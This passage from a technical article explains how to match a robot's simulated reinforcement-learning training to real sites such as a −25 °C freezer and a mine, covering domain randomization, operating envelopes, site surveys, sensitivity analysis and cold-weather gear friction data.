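# Matching a robot's simulated training to the temperature, terrain and site conditions where it will work

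## What does it mean for training conditions to match working conditions?

Many robots now move using a learned policy, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Developers mostly train these policies in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move, and then load them onto a real robot. The simulator and the workplace each have their own floor friction, slope and motor strength. Training conditions match working conditions when training in the simulator prepares the policy for the workplace. Robots sent to cold, rough or dirty places often fail because their simulated training did not prepare them for those conditions.

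Suppose a company wants one four-legged robot to inspect a frozen-food store and a mine, using the same policy at both. The store is kept at −25 °C and has a flat floor with patches of frost. The mine is warm and wet, with ramps and loose rock.

### How a robot learns in a simulator

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical walking policy. The policy takes in 45 numbers, including the body's turning speed, the direction of gravity, each joint's angle and speed, and the velocity an operator has asked for. It outputs a target angle for each of 12 joints, and a simpler controller converts those angles into torques.

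Reinforcement learning finds such a function by trial and error. The policy starts out clumsy. The simulator computes the result of each of its commands, and a formula scores that result with a number called the reward. Naik and colleagues reward the robot for keeping to the commanded velocity and penalize slips, falls and large torques. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps or until the robot falls, and the sum of its rewards is the return. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

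This takes an enormous number of attempts, so developers use simulators, where falls don't damage anything or hurt anyone. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots side by side for 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. NVIDIA, the chip maker, says a humanoid on rough ground gains about 27 minutes of experience per second of simulation.

### Two distributions over one list of settings

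A simulator's behaviour depends on its settings, which one can write as a list of numbers, or vector:

$$\xi = (\text{floor friction},\ \text{slope},\ \text{motor strength},\ \text{payload},\ \dots)$$

Each value of $\xi$ is one simulated world. The training distribution $p(\xi)$ describes how often each world comes up in training, and the deployment distribution $q(\xi)$ describes how often the robot meets the corresponding conditions at work. For the freezer, $q$ has nearly all its weight on level floors and low friction, while for the mine it has nearly all its weight on slopes and broken ground.

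Let $R(\pi,\xi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ earns on average in world $\xi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average over $p$:

$$J_p(\pi)=\sum_{\xi}p(\xi)\,R(\pi,\xi)$$

(The sum becomes an integral when the settings vary continuously.) What the company cares about is the same average taken over $q$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$J_q(\pi)-J_p(\pi)=\sum_{\xi}\big[q(\xi)-p(\xi)\big]\,R(\pi,\xi)$$

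If $p$ gives a world no weight, the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect its training score, and if the weight is small, even bad behaviour affects the score only slightly.

An invented example shows how far apart the two averages can be. Suppose 5% of training episodes are cold, and a policy always succeeds in the warm ones but fails in half of the cold ones. Its simulated success rate is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%. In the freezer every episode is cold, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. A more careful policy succeeds 97% of the time in both warm and cold episodes. Training on this $p$ selects the first policy, even though its success rate in the freezer is 47 percentage points lower. The learning algorithm is working correctly, because the first policy does have the higher average success rate under $p$.

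Naik and colleagues trained one policy only on flat simulated ground, with every setting fixed, then tested it on a real robot in an indoor replica of lunar terrain. On the side of an incline, the robot fell within a couple of seconds in nine of ten trials. Testing only on the flat part would have missed this problem, because there the robot walked about as well as it did with policies that had much more varied training.

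Such losses are usually called the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a policy moves from the simulator to a real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the "reality gap", which is the difference between the simulated and the real world, from the "performance gap", which is the difference between a policy's returns in each. The distinction matters in the freezer example, where the policy would still lose 47.5 points even if its simulator modeled cold perfectly, because the training average and the workplace average weigh cold so differently. Conversely, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that transfer can succeed without an exact copy of reality, since a robust policy can absorb some error.

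Theorists often define the gap as how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real world, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) do in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. By this definition, a robot that performs equally badly in simulation and in the mine has a large gap, even though its performance doesn't drop between the two. Nobody knows the best possible policy for a real mine, so experimenters mostly report that drop instead.

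### Domain randomization

A developer who does not know the exact friction of a frosted floor can train the robot on many friction values. Domain randomization does this for any number of settings at once. The simulator draws $\xi$ at random from chosen ranges, usually once per episode, and the developer trains one policy to work across all the draws.

Modern use of the method began with camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated pictures with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. On real webcam pictures, its average error was about 1.5 cm. They hypothesized that with enough variety in training, the real world would be just another variation to the network. They credited earlier groups who had varied friction, delays and other physics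 with a similar aim.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, then applied the method to physics on a larger scale. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while randomizing 95 settings, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the delay between commands. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed all ten trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. A network with a memory of recent events, which it can use to partly infer the physical conditions, succeeded in 89% of 28. The most relevant result for a developer with a particular site in mind is that the memory network's success rate fell to 48% when the puck's friction was held fixed in training and everything else was randomized.

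Randomizing conditions in simulation is now routine. Naik and colleagues trained one policy with a friction coefficient (the largest sideways force a contact can bear divided by the force pressing it together) fixed at 1.0, and another with values between 0.6 and 1.0. On wet vinyl, their stand-in for ice, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the first policy and in none with the second. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the two policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies performed almost the same.

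### Where the match can fail

When a robot works in simulation but fails in the freezer, its training has three likely faults, and each needs a different fix.

The simulator may not model cold. In the lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi distinguishes wrong values for things the simulator computes, such as mass or friction, from effects it does not compute. Temperature usually belongs to the second group. Aljalbout and colleagues list heat and cold among the phenomena that simulators often omit, and note that developers rarely model batteries, although a battery's voltage drops under load, varies with temperature and limits the torque that the motors can deliver. If the simulator omits these effects, no value of $\xi$ represents the freezer, and more training episodes will not change that. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues derive do not cover this case either, because they assume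 that the real world is somewhere in the simulated family.

A simulator can leave out important effects even when the robot handles ordinary objects. *PGDG* (2026) reports a two-armed robot that handled cardboard boxes, with 40 real trials for each of four tasks. The main cause of failure was slipping, which the paper attributes mostly to the cardboard giving way at the surface and edges, whereas the simulator treated it as rigid. The soft box had lower effective friction and also changed the direction of the contact forces. Training on a wider range of frictions might have imitated the lower grip, but hardly the change of direction. The way to fix a missing effect is to add it to the simulator, based on physics or measurements. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes an early case from 2018 in which randomizing the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot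 walking. Its developers first had to improve the actuator model, the part of the simulator that computes the torque a joint delivers for a given command.

Training can also fail to match the site when the simulator varies the right setting over too narrow a range. For example, friction from 0.6 to 1.0 leaves out a floor at 0.2. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual rule that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. Performance tends to decline gradually outside the range. In a simulated box-pushing test, *TAM* (2026), a work on correcting the torques of robot arms, raised joint friction to two and three times the top of its randomized range. Without the correction, success fell from 84% with no mismatch to 75% and then 59%. Failure can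 also be more abrupt. A humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) walked in the laboratory after ordinary domain randomization. On rough terrain, with modified feet that were 3 kg heavier and gripped differently, it fell with every policy trained that way. The test changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear which change caused the falls.

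The obvious fix is to extend the training range, either using measurements of the site or by widening it as the policy improves. Extending it too far leads to the remaining fault, where the range includes the site's values but they come up too rarely in training, as with the 5% of cold episodes above.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared training ranges of different widths. They trained three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, varying mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length. The narrowest range scaled friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and the widest by 0.3 to 2.0. They tested the policies in worlds outside the narrowest range. Policies trained on the two widest ranges, which contained all the test worlds, did not consistently outperform those trained on narrower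 ones. On one task, even policies trained on the narrowest range did well. All the tests were simulated, and the researchers reported only the best training run for each case, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to hardware.

The result is less surprising given how much more the training had to cover. From the narrowest setup to the widest, the friction range grows by a factor of 2.8, the mass range by 4.3, and the other ranges by similar amounts. Together, the five wider ranges spread the same number of episodes over a space about 600 times larger. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) states that, with many settings, uniform sampling has an exponentially small chance of drawing a world close to the real one. Training in one world does help a policy in similar worlds, or randomizing 95 settings could never have worked. But one drawback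 of a wide range is caution, since a policy that must cope with every floor may shuffle even on a good one.

Developers can sample rare values more often in training, or score them separately so that a good average doesn't hide poor results on them. Some methods train for the worst cases instead of the average. He and Xu judge this worthwhile when the working conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but think it reduces performance unnecessarily otherwise.

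A training distribution $p$ is a good match if it yields a policy that does well under the working distribution $q$, even if the two distributions look different. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that occasionally misjudges its position and is much closer to an obstacle than it should be. Such errors are rare at work, so if $p = q$, random sampling may include too few for the policy to learn a response. Yet collisions do so much harm that the best policy is one that avoids them. A developer may therefore want far more frost, rockfall or position error in training than either site will ever produce.

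Running the policy in a simulator set to the values measured at the site helps to tell these faults apart. If the policy fails there, the problem is the training range or the sampling, or the task is beyond the robot. If it succeeds there but fails in the real freezer, the simulator lacks something or the measurements are wrong.

### Why a mismatch is a safety matter

Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that moving it to a real robot can then endanger the machine, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Based on its 97.5% success rate, the company in the example expects one inspection in 40 to fail, but in the freezer one in two fails, perhaps in an aisle where people are working. Deployment consists of copying the trained network onto the robot, so any ten robots the company adds will all have the same weakness in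 the cold.

There may also be no warning that a robot has left the conditions it was trained for, because an ordinary policy outputs joint angles in unfamiliar conditions just as it does in familiar ones. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, observes that with modern policies it is hard to tell whether the robot is still within its training distribution, or whether it has reached a part of that distribution where it had too little experience to be reliable. Agia describes failures during deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible.

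How a policy fails matters as much as how often it fails. After Naik and colleagues added slopes to the training, the robot either crossed the incline or stopped partway. They suspect it had learned to avoid the penalty for falling. A plain success rate counts stopping and falling as the same failure, but on a mine ramp a robot that stops is in the way, while one that falls can slide into somebody.

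## How do developers find out which site conditions matter?

The company with the freezer and the mine cannot copy every property of both places into a simulator, so it has to find the ones that change how well the robot works. A sensible order is to list the conditions the robot should handle, survey each site, work out how each condition could make the robot fail, turn the conditions into simulator settings, and then rank the settings by how much they reduce the policy's performance. The ranking needs only a computer, but it covers only the settings that somebody thought to include, so developers who skip the earlier steps may miss conditions that matter.

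### Stating the operating envelope

A robot's operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The most developed version is the operational design domain, used for self-driving vehicles. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, sorts conditions into scenery (such as road type, gradient and surface), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light and radio links) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself).

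ISO separates the design domain, which is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where people will use it. Either domain can be larger than the other. If the place has conditions outside the design domain, the developer must deal with the extra risk, for instance by giving the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre. The frozen-food store's target domain includes air at −25 °C whether or not any robot can work there.

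*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British forerunner of ISO 34503, gives an example from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial's design domain allowed wet surfaces, shallow snow, wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm per hour, but excluded ice, potholes and loose surfaces. The taxonomy mentions temperature only in a note, as something developers may take into account, while ISO 34503 gives air temperature its own entry. The British document has since become *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying ISO 34503.

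*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the design domain as a subset of all the conditions vehicles can meet, specified by statements about attributes such as surface or weather. This subset can set the outer limits of a training distribution, but it does not specify how often each condition occurs, so a developer needs records from the site to decide how often each value should come up in training.

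Other industries have borrowed the idea. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" for ships, proposed by Rødseth and colleagues, that also covers the human operators' abilities. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for farming.

Robot makers do not seem to share a comparable format. The closest is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), which is used to record the conditions of a robot test. It covers lighting, interference with sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface, and boundaries such as walls and drops. Manufacturers set the working limits themselves.

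The standard's categories suit factories better than freezers or mines. An earlier edition, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019), has five temperature levels. The lowest covers everything at or below 0 °C, so tests at −1 °C and −25 °C would get the same label. In both editions, the steepest slope level starts at a grade of 16%, or about 9°, so it includes both a moderately steep ramp and a mountainside. A developer setting up a simulator therefore needs to record the actual measurements.

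ISO's safety standard for driverless warehouse trucks, *Industrial trucks* (2023), doesn't cover the additional hazards of severe conditions or potentially explosive environments. It gives freezers as an example of severe conditions, and some mines are potentially explosive. The company therefore can't assume that a truck built to this standard is safe at either site.

### Makers' temperature limits

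Robot makers do publish data sheets. *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (De Benedittis, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2025) lists specifications for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot sold for industrial inspection. The robot has an operating range of 0 to 40 °C, a top walking speed of 1 m/s and a sealing grade of IP67, which means protection against dust and brief immersion in water. The list includes no limits for slope or floor friction.

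The example freezer is 25 degrees below the bottom of that range, and some freezers are colder still. HSE's *Chilled and frozen food products*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, mentions blast freezers that run as cold as −30 °C. Some ordinary forklifts aren't rated for that cold either. Jungheinrich rates its EFG 213 forklift for −20 to 40 °C and requires special equipment and authorization for trucks that constantly work in extreme temperatures or big swings in humidity.

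*MIL-HDBK-1032/2*, a US military handbook that covers cold-storage warehouses, describes the equipment trucks need in the cold. Trucks that move between a normal warehouse and areas at 0 °C need protection against condensation. Trucks that work continuously between 0 and −29 °C, or move in and out of areas as cold as −40 °C, also need battery heaters and changes to their hydraulics. The example freezer falls in the second category.

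A robot may still work at temperatures below its stated limit. ANYmal C might walk well at −5 °C, and its maker may not have tested it there or may not want to guarantee it. But below the limit the company has no assurance from the maker about the battery, seals or electronics, and training can't make up for a battery that delivers too little current. The company should therefore settle the hardware before training, either by choosing a robot with a suitable rating or by agreeing modifications with the maker.

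Some users can choose their conditions. When De Benedittis and colleagues sent an ANYmal C onto Alpine scree with slopes of up to 30°, they went in July, partly for the good weather and lack of snow. But a robot in a freezer has to work at −25 °C all year.

### Surveying the site

A survey should begin with the places that matter most. *Enhancing Worker Safety in Harbors Using Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a project that identified the critical areas of a port before analysing how a four-legged robot could inspect them. In a warehouse, the surveyor can follow the goods from the gate through storage to despatch, as the site manager does in HSE's *Example risk assessment for cold storage warehousing*. The route should also include the robot's charging station and any place where the robot waits.

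Surveyors need to look for the causes of site conditions as well as the conditions themselves. HSE's *Ice build up in cold store costs time and money* describes a frozen-food factory where forklifts kept damaging a six-metre sliding door. The door then stood ajar for long periods, humid air came in, and workers slipped on the ice that formed. The factory fitted a fast roller door and gave the forklifts more room to turn. Staff reported no slipping accidents in the next nine months.

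A single friction reading in that factory would have depended heavily on when it was taken, because the factory had to defrost the store at intervals and the floor was presumably cleaner just afterwards. The surveyor should note the date of the last defrost and measure again before the next one. The Cold Chain Federation, a British trade body, advises regular physical inspections to catch ice build-up, so a well-run store may already hold useful records. Sometimes it is better to mend the door, which may cost less than training a robot for ice and also helps the people who work there.

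Averages don't show short events such as gusts. Khastgir specifies wind speed both as an average, ideally over 2 to 10 minutes, and as a gust, the peak of a three-second rolling mean. Average temperatures can also mislead. If a robot spends 40 minutes of each hour in a freezer at −25 °C and 20 minutes on a loading dock at 11 °C, the average is −13 °C, a temperature it encounters only briefly as it passes through the doorway.

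The order in which a robot encounters conditions also matters. Forkliftaction's *8 top tips to efficient cold store forklift operations*, from the trade press, describes how moisture condenses on trucks that leave the cold and can turn to ice when they go back in. A robot that never leaves the freezer avoids this problem. Cleland and Love note in *Options for control of moisture in loading docks for refrigerated facilities* that condensation or ice can also make surfaces in the dock slippery.

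ASTM International's 2019 edition defines an environment as "transitional" if conditions differ from one area to another, and "dynamic" if they change over time during a test. A freezer doorway is transitional, and it also becomes dynamic when somebody leaves the door open. The edition also defines the transition distance, over which conditions change, and the change time. The log should record each of the robot's crossings, the time it spends on each side and the humidity of the dock.

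If the simulator draws one temperature per episode, the policy never trains on a move between warm and cold areas. To include these moves, the company has to either change the simulator's settings partway through an episode or start episodes from states taken from the log, such as a warm robot that has just entered the freezer.

Sometimes developers cannot survey a site in advance. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that lowers sensors into the holes that miners drill for explosives in open-pit mines. Safety rules often prevented its developers from collecting data at a mine beforehand. They mainly knew the average diameter of the holes and the approximate height of the piles of drilling waste around them. They expected cameras to work poorly in harsh light and on rock of uniform colour, so they relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They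 also chose a method they could adjust for each site over learned detectors, which would have needed many labelled examples.

That option is less attractive for a walking policy on loose rock. A developer without access can start with wide ranges based on similar mines and narrow them after the robot's first supervised visits. Satellite positioning is also unavailable underground, whereas the open-pit robot could use it to get within a few metres of each hole.

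### From conditions to simulator settings

After the survey, the developer traces each condition to a part of the robot, then to a change in how the robot moves, and finally to the harm that could follow. Engineers call this process failure mode and effects analysis when it is done systematically. In the freezer, for example, cold can lower the battery's voltage, which reduces the motors' torque, so that a leg moves too slowly to catch a slip and the robot falls in an aisle where someone is working.

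The company can start from experience with other machines. The heaters, hydraulic changes and condensation protection described in the military handbook show which parts of a truck the cold affects. A robot with electric motors has no hydraulic oil, but its gears contain grease, which also thickens in the cold. ASTM International's 2019 edition adds that temperature can shorten battery life and slow recharging.

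The developer then checks whether the simulator has a number for each link in the chain. The table shows this check for the company's two sites.

| Condition | Part of the robot it affects | Simulator setting | How to measure it on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer: air at about −25 °C | Battery, joints, rubber feet or gripper pads | Battery voltage, torque limit, joint friction, contact friction | Logging thermometers at robot height in several aisles; the robot's own motor and battery readings |
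| Freezer: frost and ice patches | Feet | Friction coefficient, different for each patch | Drag meter, or a force gauge pulling a weighted robot foot; a dated map of the ice |
| Freezer: trips to and from a warm dock | Joints, battery, lenses, electronics | Temperature-related settings that change during an episode; blurred or missing images; no setting for a short circuit | Temperature and humidity logger on the robot; times of door openings and crossings |
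| Mine: ramps | Leg motors, battery, feet | Slope angle and length | Inclinometer or laser scan |
| Mine: loose rock | Feet and legs | Height and spacing of bumps; whether stones move underfoot | Laser scan, photographs with a scale, slips recorded on a trial walk |
| Mine: water and mud | Feet, seals | Friction, softness of the ground; no setting for a leak | Depth stick, drag test, repeat visits as water levels change |
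| Mine: warm, humid air | Motors, electronics | Starting temperature of the motors, torque limit | Temperature and humidity logger; motor readings after a long climb |
| Mine: darkness and dust | Cameras and lidar | Image brightness, sensor noise, missing distance readings | Light meter, particle counter, sample recordings |
| Mine: no satellite signal and patchy radio | Position estimate, link to the operator | Drift in estimated position; delayed or lost commands | Trial walk past surveyed markers with a signal meter |

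A few entries, such as condensation, have no simulator setting. Training can't teach a policy to survive a short circuit, so the company has to protect the robot with seals, heaters or a different route, and then test that protection on real hardware. Leaks need the same approach, although ANYmal C's IP67 rating makes them less of a concern.

Friction needs particular care. ASTM International's 2019 edition refers to a test in which a small sled drags a sensor across a wet hard floor. The result may not match the friction of a robot's foot on frost, since the material and pressure are different. Pulling the actual foot across the surface is cruder but closer to what the simulator needs. If the foot carries 100 N and starts to slide at a sideways pull of 20 N, the friction coefficient is 0.2. On scree, De Benedittis and colleagues used a metric of the robot's slippage to judge how mobile the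 stones were.

### Ranking the settings

The list is now long, and the company cannot measure everything equally well or train equally hard on all of it. Sensitivity analysis helps it choose. The developer takes a trained policy $\pi$, runs it in a baseline world $\xi_0$, changes setting $i$ to a bad value from the site log, and records the loss of performance:

$$L_i = R(\pi,\xi_0) - R(\pi,\xi_0 \text{ with setting } i \text{ changed})$$

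Here $R$ can be the return from the reward formula or something easier to interpret, such as the success rate. The developer should count falls and stops separately. The estimated loss also varies by chance. If the success rate is about 95%, an estimate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so ranking settings whose losses differ by one percentage point takes several thousand episodes per setting. A modern graphics card can run these quickly.

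Varying one setting at a time has a serious weakness, because it misses combinations. A robot braking on a downhill ramp shows why. If its speed is $v$, the slope angle is $\theta$, the friction coefficient is $\mu$ and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the shortest distance in which it can stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)}$$

The stopping-distance formula ignores how the legs move, so a real robot will need more distance to stop. At 1 m/s on a flat floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the formula gives 6 cm. Ice with a coefficient of 0.2 adds 19 cm on the flat, and a 15% downhill ramp adds less than 2 cm on the dry floor. Adding these separate effects predicts about 27 cm for an icy ramp, but the formula gives 103 cm. The ice removes most of the grip, and on the ramp the robot needs most of what is left to resist gravity. On this ice, the robot cannot stop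 at all once the slope reaches a 20% grade, where the grade equals the friction coefficient.

A weak battery can combine with an icy ramp in a similar way. On a dry ramp the robot climbs more slowly but keeps its footing. On an icy ramp with a full battery it slips and catches itself with a quick step. With a weak battery on ice, it slips and the step comes too late. Suppose simulated tests gave these invented success rates:

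| | Dry ramp | Icy ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Full battery | 98% | 93% |
| Weak battery | 96% | 55% |

When the developer changes one condition at a time, the battery causes a loss of 2 points and the ice a loss of 5, so the developer might well leave the battery out of training. Together they cause a loss of 43 points. The extra 36 points come from the interaction between them, which the developer can find only by testing both at once. Khastgir similarly advises developers to consider heavy rain and strong wind together as well as separately.

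Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with a good and a bad value each give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but Peng and colleagues' 95 settings give 4,465 pairs alone, and far too many full combinations to run. Developers can instead vary settings in groups. Cold changes battery voltage, joint friction and rubber grip at the same time, so a developer can switch all three from their warm values to their cold ones together. If the policy's performance hardly drops, the whole group can get less attention, though two effects may have cancelled out. If performance does drop, the developer splits the group to find which settings are responsible.

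Another remedy is to draw all the settings at random and calculate how much each contributes to the variation in the results. The total effect of setting $i$ is

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{all settings except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

To calculate $T_i$, the developer holds the other settings still, varies setting $i$, and takes the variance of the results. The developer then averages this variance over many values of the other settings and divides it by the overall variance. If the four worlds in the table are equally likely, varying the battery produces a variance of 1 on the dry ramp and 361 on the icy one, which average 181. The overall variance is about 313, so the battery's total effect is 0.58. The ramp's is 0.68. The two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. By this measure the battery matters nearly as much as the ice, although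 its separate loss was only 2 points.

Any such ranking depends on the ranges the developer puts in. If the battery is weak in one simulated world out of a hundred instead of one in two, its total effect shrinks, even though the robot is just as likely to fall when the bad combination occurs. Developers therefore have a safety reason to look at the worst combinations as well as the variance.

The ranking also applies only to the policy that was tested. A policy trained without ice may be very sensitive to friction, while one trained on ice may be limited by something else, so the developer should repeat the analysis after retraining. The developer can also retrain the policy with one setting held fixed and measure how much performance drops, as Peng and colleagues did with puck friction. This shows how much varying that setting in training helps, which is closer to what the developer wants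 to know, but each setting requires a new training run.

The company can also use the results to revise the operating envelope. In the invented example, it could allow icy ramps and weak batteries separately but not together, by sending the robot onto an icy ramp only when it has enough charge. Khastgir gives a similar rule for cars, with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and warns that a simple checklist may not capture such dependencies. A data sheet that gives only a temperature range doesn't capture them either.

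## What does cold do to a robot's joints, grippers and battery?

Cold thickens the grease in a robot's gears and raises the resistance inside its battery, and both changes leave less torque for the task. It also stiffens the robot's rubber parts, which makes it harder for the robot to hold things. A developer needs measurements of these effects to simulate them, but most of the available measurements from below 0 °C come from single parts on test benches, not from whole robots.

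### Grease and gear friction

Electric motors turn fast with little torque, so most robot joints have a gearbox that trades speed for torque. Grease keeps the gear teeth and bearings from grinding on each other. As the grease cools, its viscosity, or resistance to flow, climbs steeply. Engineers often describe this with an Arrhenius equation:

$$\eta(T)=\eta_0\,e^{E_a/(R_gT)}$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature, $R_g$ is the gas constant, and $\eta_0$ and $E_a$ depend on the lubricant. Unlike oil, grease behaves like a soft solid until the stress on it passes a threshold, which also rises in the cold. A motor starting a cold gear therefore has to exceed this threshold before the grease will flow.

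Once the gear is moving, friction depends on speed as well. The usual description is the Stribeck curve. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, use a version in which the main terms change with temperature. Apart from a smoothing step near zero speed, it is

$$\tau_f(\omega,T)=\Big[\tau_C(T)+\big(\tau_S(T)-\tau_C(T)\big)e^{-(|\omega|/\omega_S(T))^{\delta}}\Big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\omega)+\sigma_v(T)\,\omega$$

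At very low speed $\omega$, the friction torque is close to the static value $\tau_S$. As the gear speeds up, lubricant separates the surfaces and the part in square brackets falls towards the lower value $\tau_C$. The speed $\omega_S$ and the exponent $\delta$ fix how quickly it falls. The last term, $\sigma_v\omega$, is the drag of the grease itself, which grows with speed. Each temperature-dependent term is a quadratic, for example

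$$\sigma_v(T)=\sigma_0+\sigma_1T+\sigma_2T^2$$

with coefficients fitted to measurements.

Standard industrial robots have no sensor inside the gearbox, so Bauer and colleagues estimated the temperature of the grease. They tested a large gearbox of the kind found in the base joint of a heavy industrial robot, and their estimates were off by 1.3 °C on average. To show why temperature matters, they cite a 2010 paper co-written by Márton, which found that a difference of 50 °C changes friction parameters by 40% to 60%. The grease in their own tests ranged from about 20 to 50 °C, so their measurements don't show whether that figure holds in the freezer, which is 45 °C colder than an ordinary room.

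Other friction studies cover much the same temperature range. Wolf and Iskandar (2018), in *Extending a Dynamic Friction Model with Nonlinear Viscous and Thermal Dependency*, measured a motor and gear from a humanoid's arm between 24 and 50 °C, and found that temperature and speed had strong, nonlinear effects. Iskandar and Wolf (2019), in *Dynamic friction model with thermal and load dependency*, added the effect of the load on the joint. Bittencourt and colleagues, whose work Bauer and colleagues review, describe the thermal part of viscous friction with an exponential instead of a quadratic. The two forms may fit equally well within the measured range, but they can give very different friction estimates far below it, and the warm data can't be used to determine which is right.

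### Measurements below zero

The most useful cold measurements come from *Experimental Assessment of Behavior of TwinSpin Precision Reducers Under Low Temperatures* (2026). Engineers tested two identical precision gears in a climate chamber, one with an ordinary grease (Vigo RE-0) and the other with a low-temperature grease (Castrol TT-1). They held each gear at the test temperature for at least an hour, then turned it slowly and recorded the highest torque in the first three output turns.

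| Temperature | Starting torque, ordinary grease | Starting torque, low-temperature grease |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 0.21 Nm | 0.20 Nm |
| 10 °C | 0.28–0.29 Nm | almost unchanged |
| −10 °C | 0.58–0.60 Nm | slightly higher |
| −20 °C | 1.0–1.1 Nm | under 0.30 Nm |

With the ordinary grease, the starting torque was five times as high at −20 °C as at 24 °C. A straight line through the readings at 24 and 10 °C would predict about 0.45 Nm at −20 °C, less than half the measured torque. An Arrhenius curve through the warmest and coldest readings suggests that the torque would be about a quarter higher at −25 °C than at −20 °C.

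The two gears are almost indistinguishable in a warm room, so a developer who tests only there can't tell which grease a joint contains. The data sheet may not help either, because Vigo RE-0 is listed for use down to −40 °C, yet a gear full of it evidently doesn't turn easily at −20 °C.

The engineers also accelerated the gears to 3,000 turns per minute. Even with low-temperature grease, the torque at that speed nearly doubled, from 0.59 Nm at 10 °C to 1.06 Nm at −20 °C. The top-speed figures for the ordinary grease are inconsistent, because a torque of almost 7 Nm would take about 2.2 kW, but the reported power is just over 1.5 kW. The starting torques are therefore safer to use, though they exclude the effects of a load and of the input shaft's seal, which the engineers had removed.

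Many robot arms use a different gear, the harmonic drive, in which an oval plug presses the teeth of a thin steel cup into a rigid ring. Roberts, Bridgeman and colleagues (2015), in *The Performance and Life of Fluid-Lubricated Harmonic Drive Gears*, tested two of these gears in a vacuum, for use in spacecraft. With one space grease at 90 °C, about 80% of the motor's work reached the output for most of the test. At −25 °C, about 20% did, and that fell to about 10% as the gear wore. To produce the same output torque, the motor has to supply four times as much torque at 20% efficiency as at 80%.

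This overstates the loss in a heavily loaded joint. The gears carried only 4 Nm of their rated 40 Nm, and part of the friction does not depend on load. If the friction torque at 20% efficiency stayed the same at full load, the efficiency would be about 71%. Efficiency also changes as the gear ages. In the gear with the other grease, the difference between hot and cold narrowed with use, until the efficiency was 55% hot and 45% cold. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the grease had lost much of its oil by then. A friction value measured on a new robot may therefore be too high or too low a year later.

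A developer may be able to start with the manufacturer's own data instead of papers about other gears. Nabtesco, which makes gears for industrial robots, includes low-temperature characteristics in its catalogue. ZeroErr's *eRob High and Low Temperature Reliability Test Report* warns that ordinary grease may stop the company's joints from working properly in the cold, and ZeroErr offers versions with low-temperature grease. The freezer company should ask about grease before it orders a robot, since changing it in a dozen finished joints is a lot more work.

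Friction also affects how a robot senses contact. Many industrial arms have no force sensors, so their software takes the motor torque, subtracts what gravity, motion and friction account for, and treats the remainder as an outside force. *Learning-Based Adaption of Robotic Friction Models* (Scholl, Iskandar and colleagues, 2023) describes this calculation and notes that friction in harmonic drives depends strongly on temperature. If the friction model is set for warm grease, the software can register the extra friction from cold grease as a collision and stop the arm. Staff who get tired of false alarms may raise the force threshold for stopping, and the arm will then push harder on a person before it stops. Scholl and colleagues corrected a friction model for new conditions with less than a minute of data. If their method also works on cold joints, an arm could update its model soon after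 it enters a freezer.

### The battery and the motor

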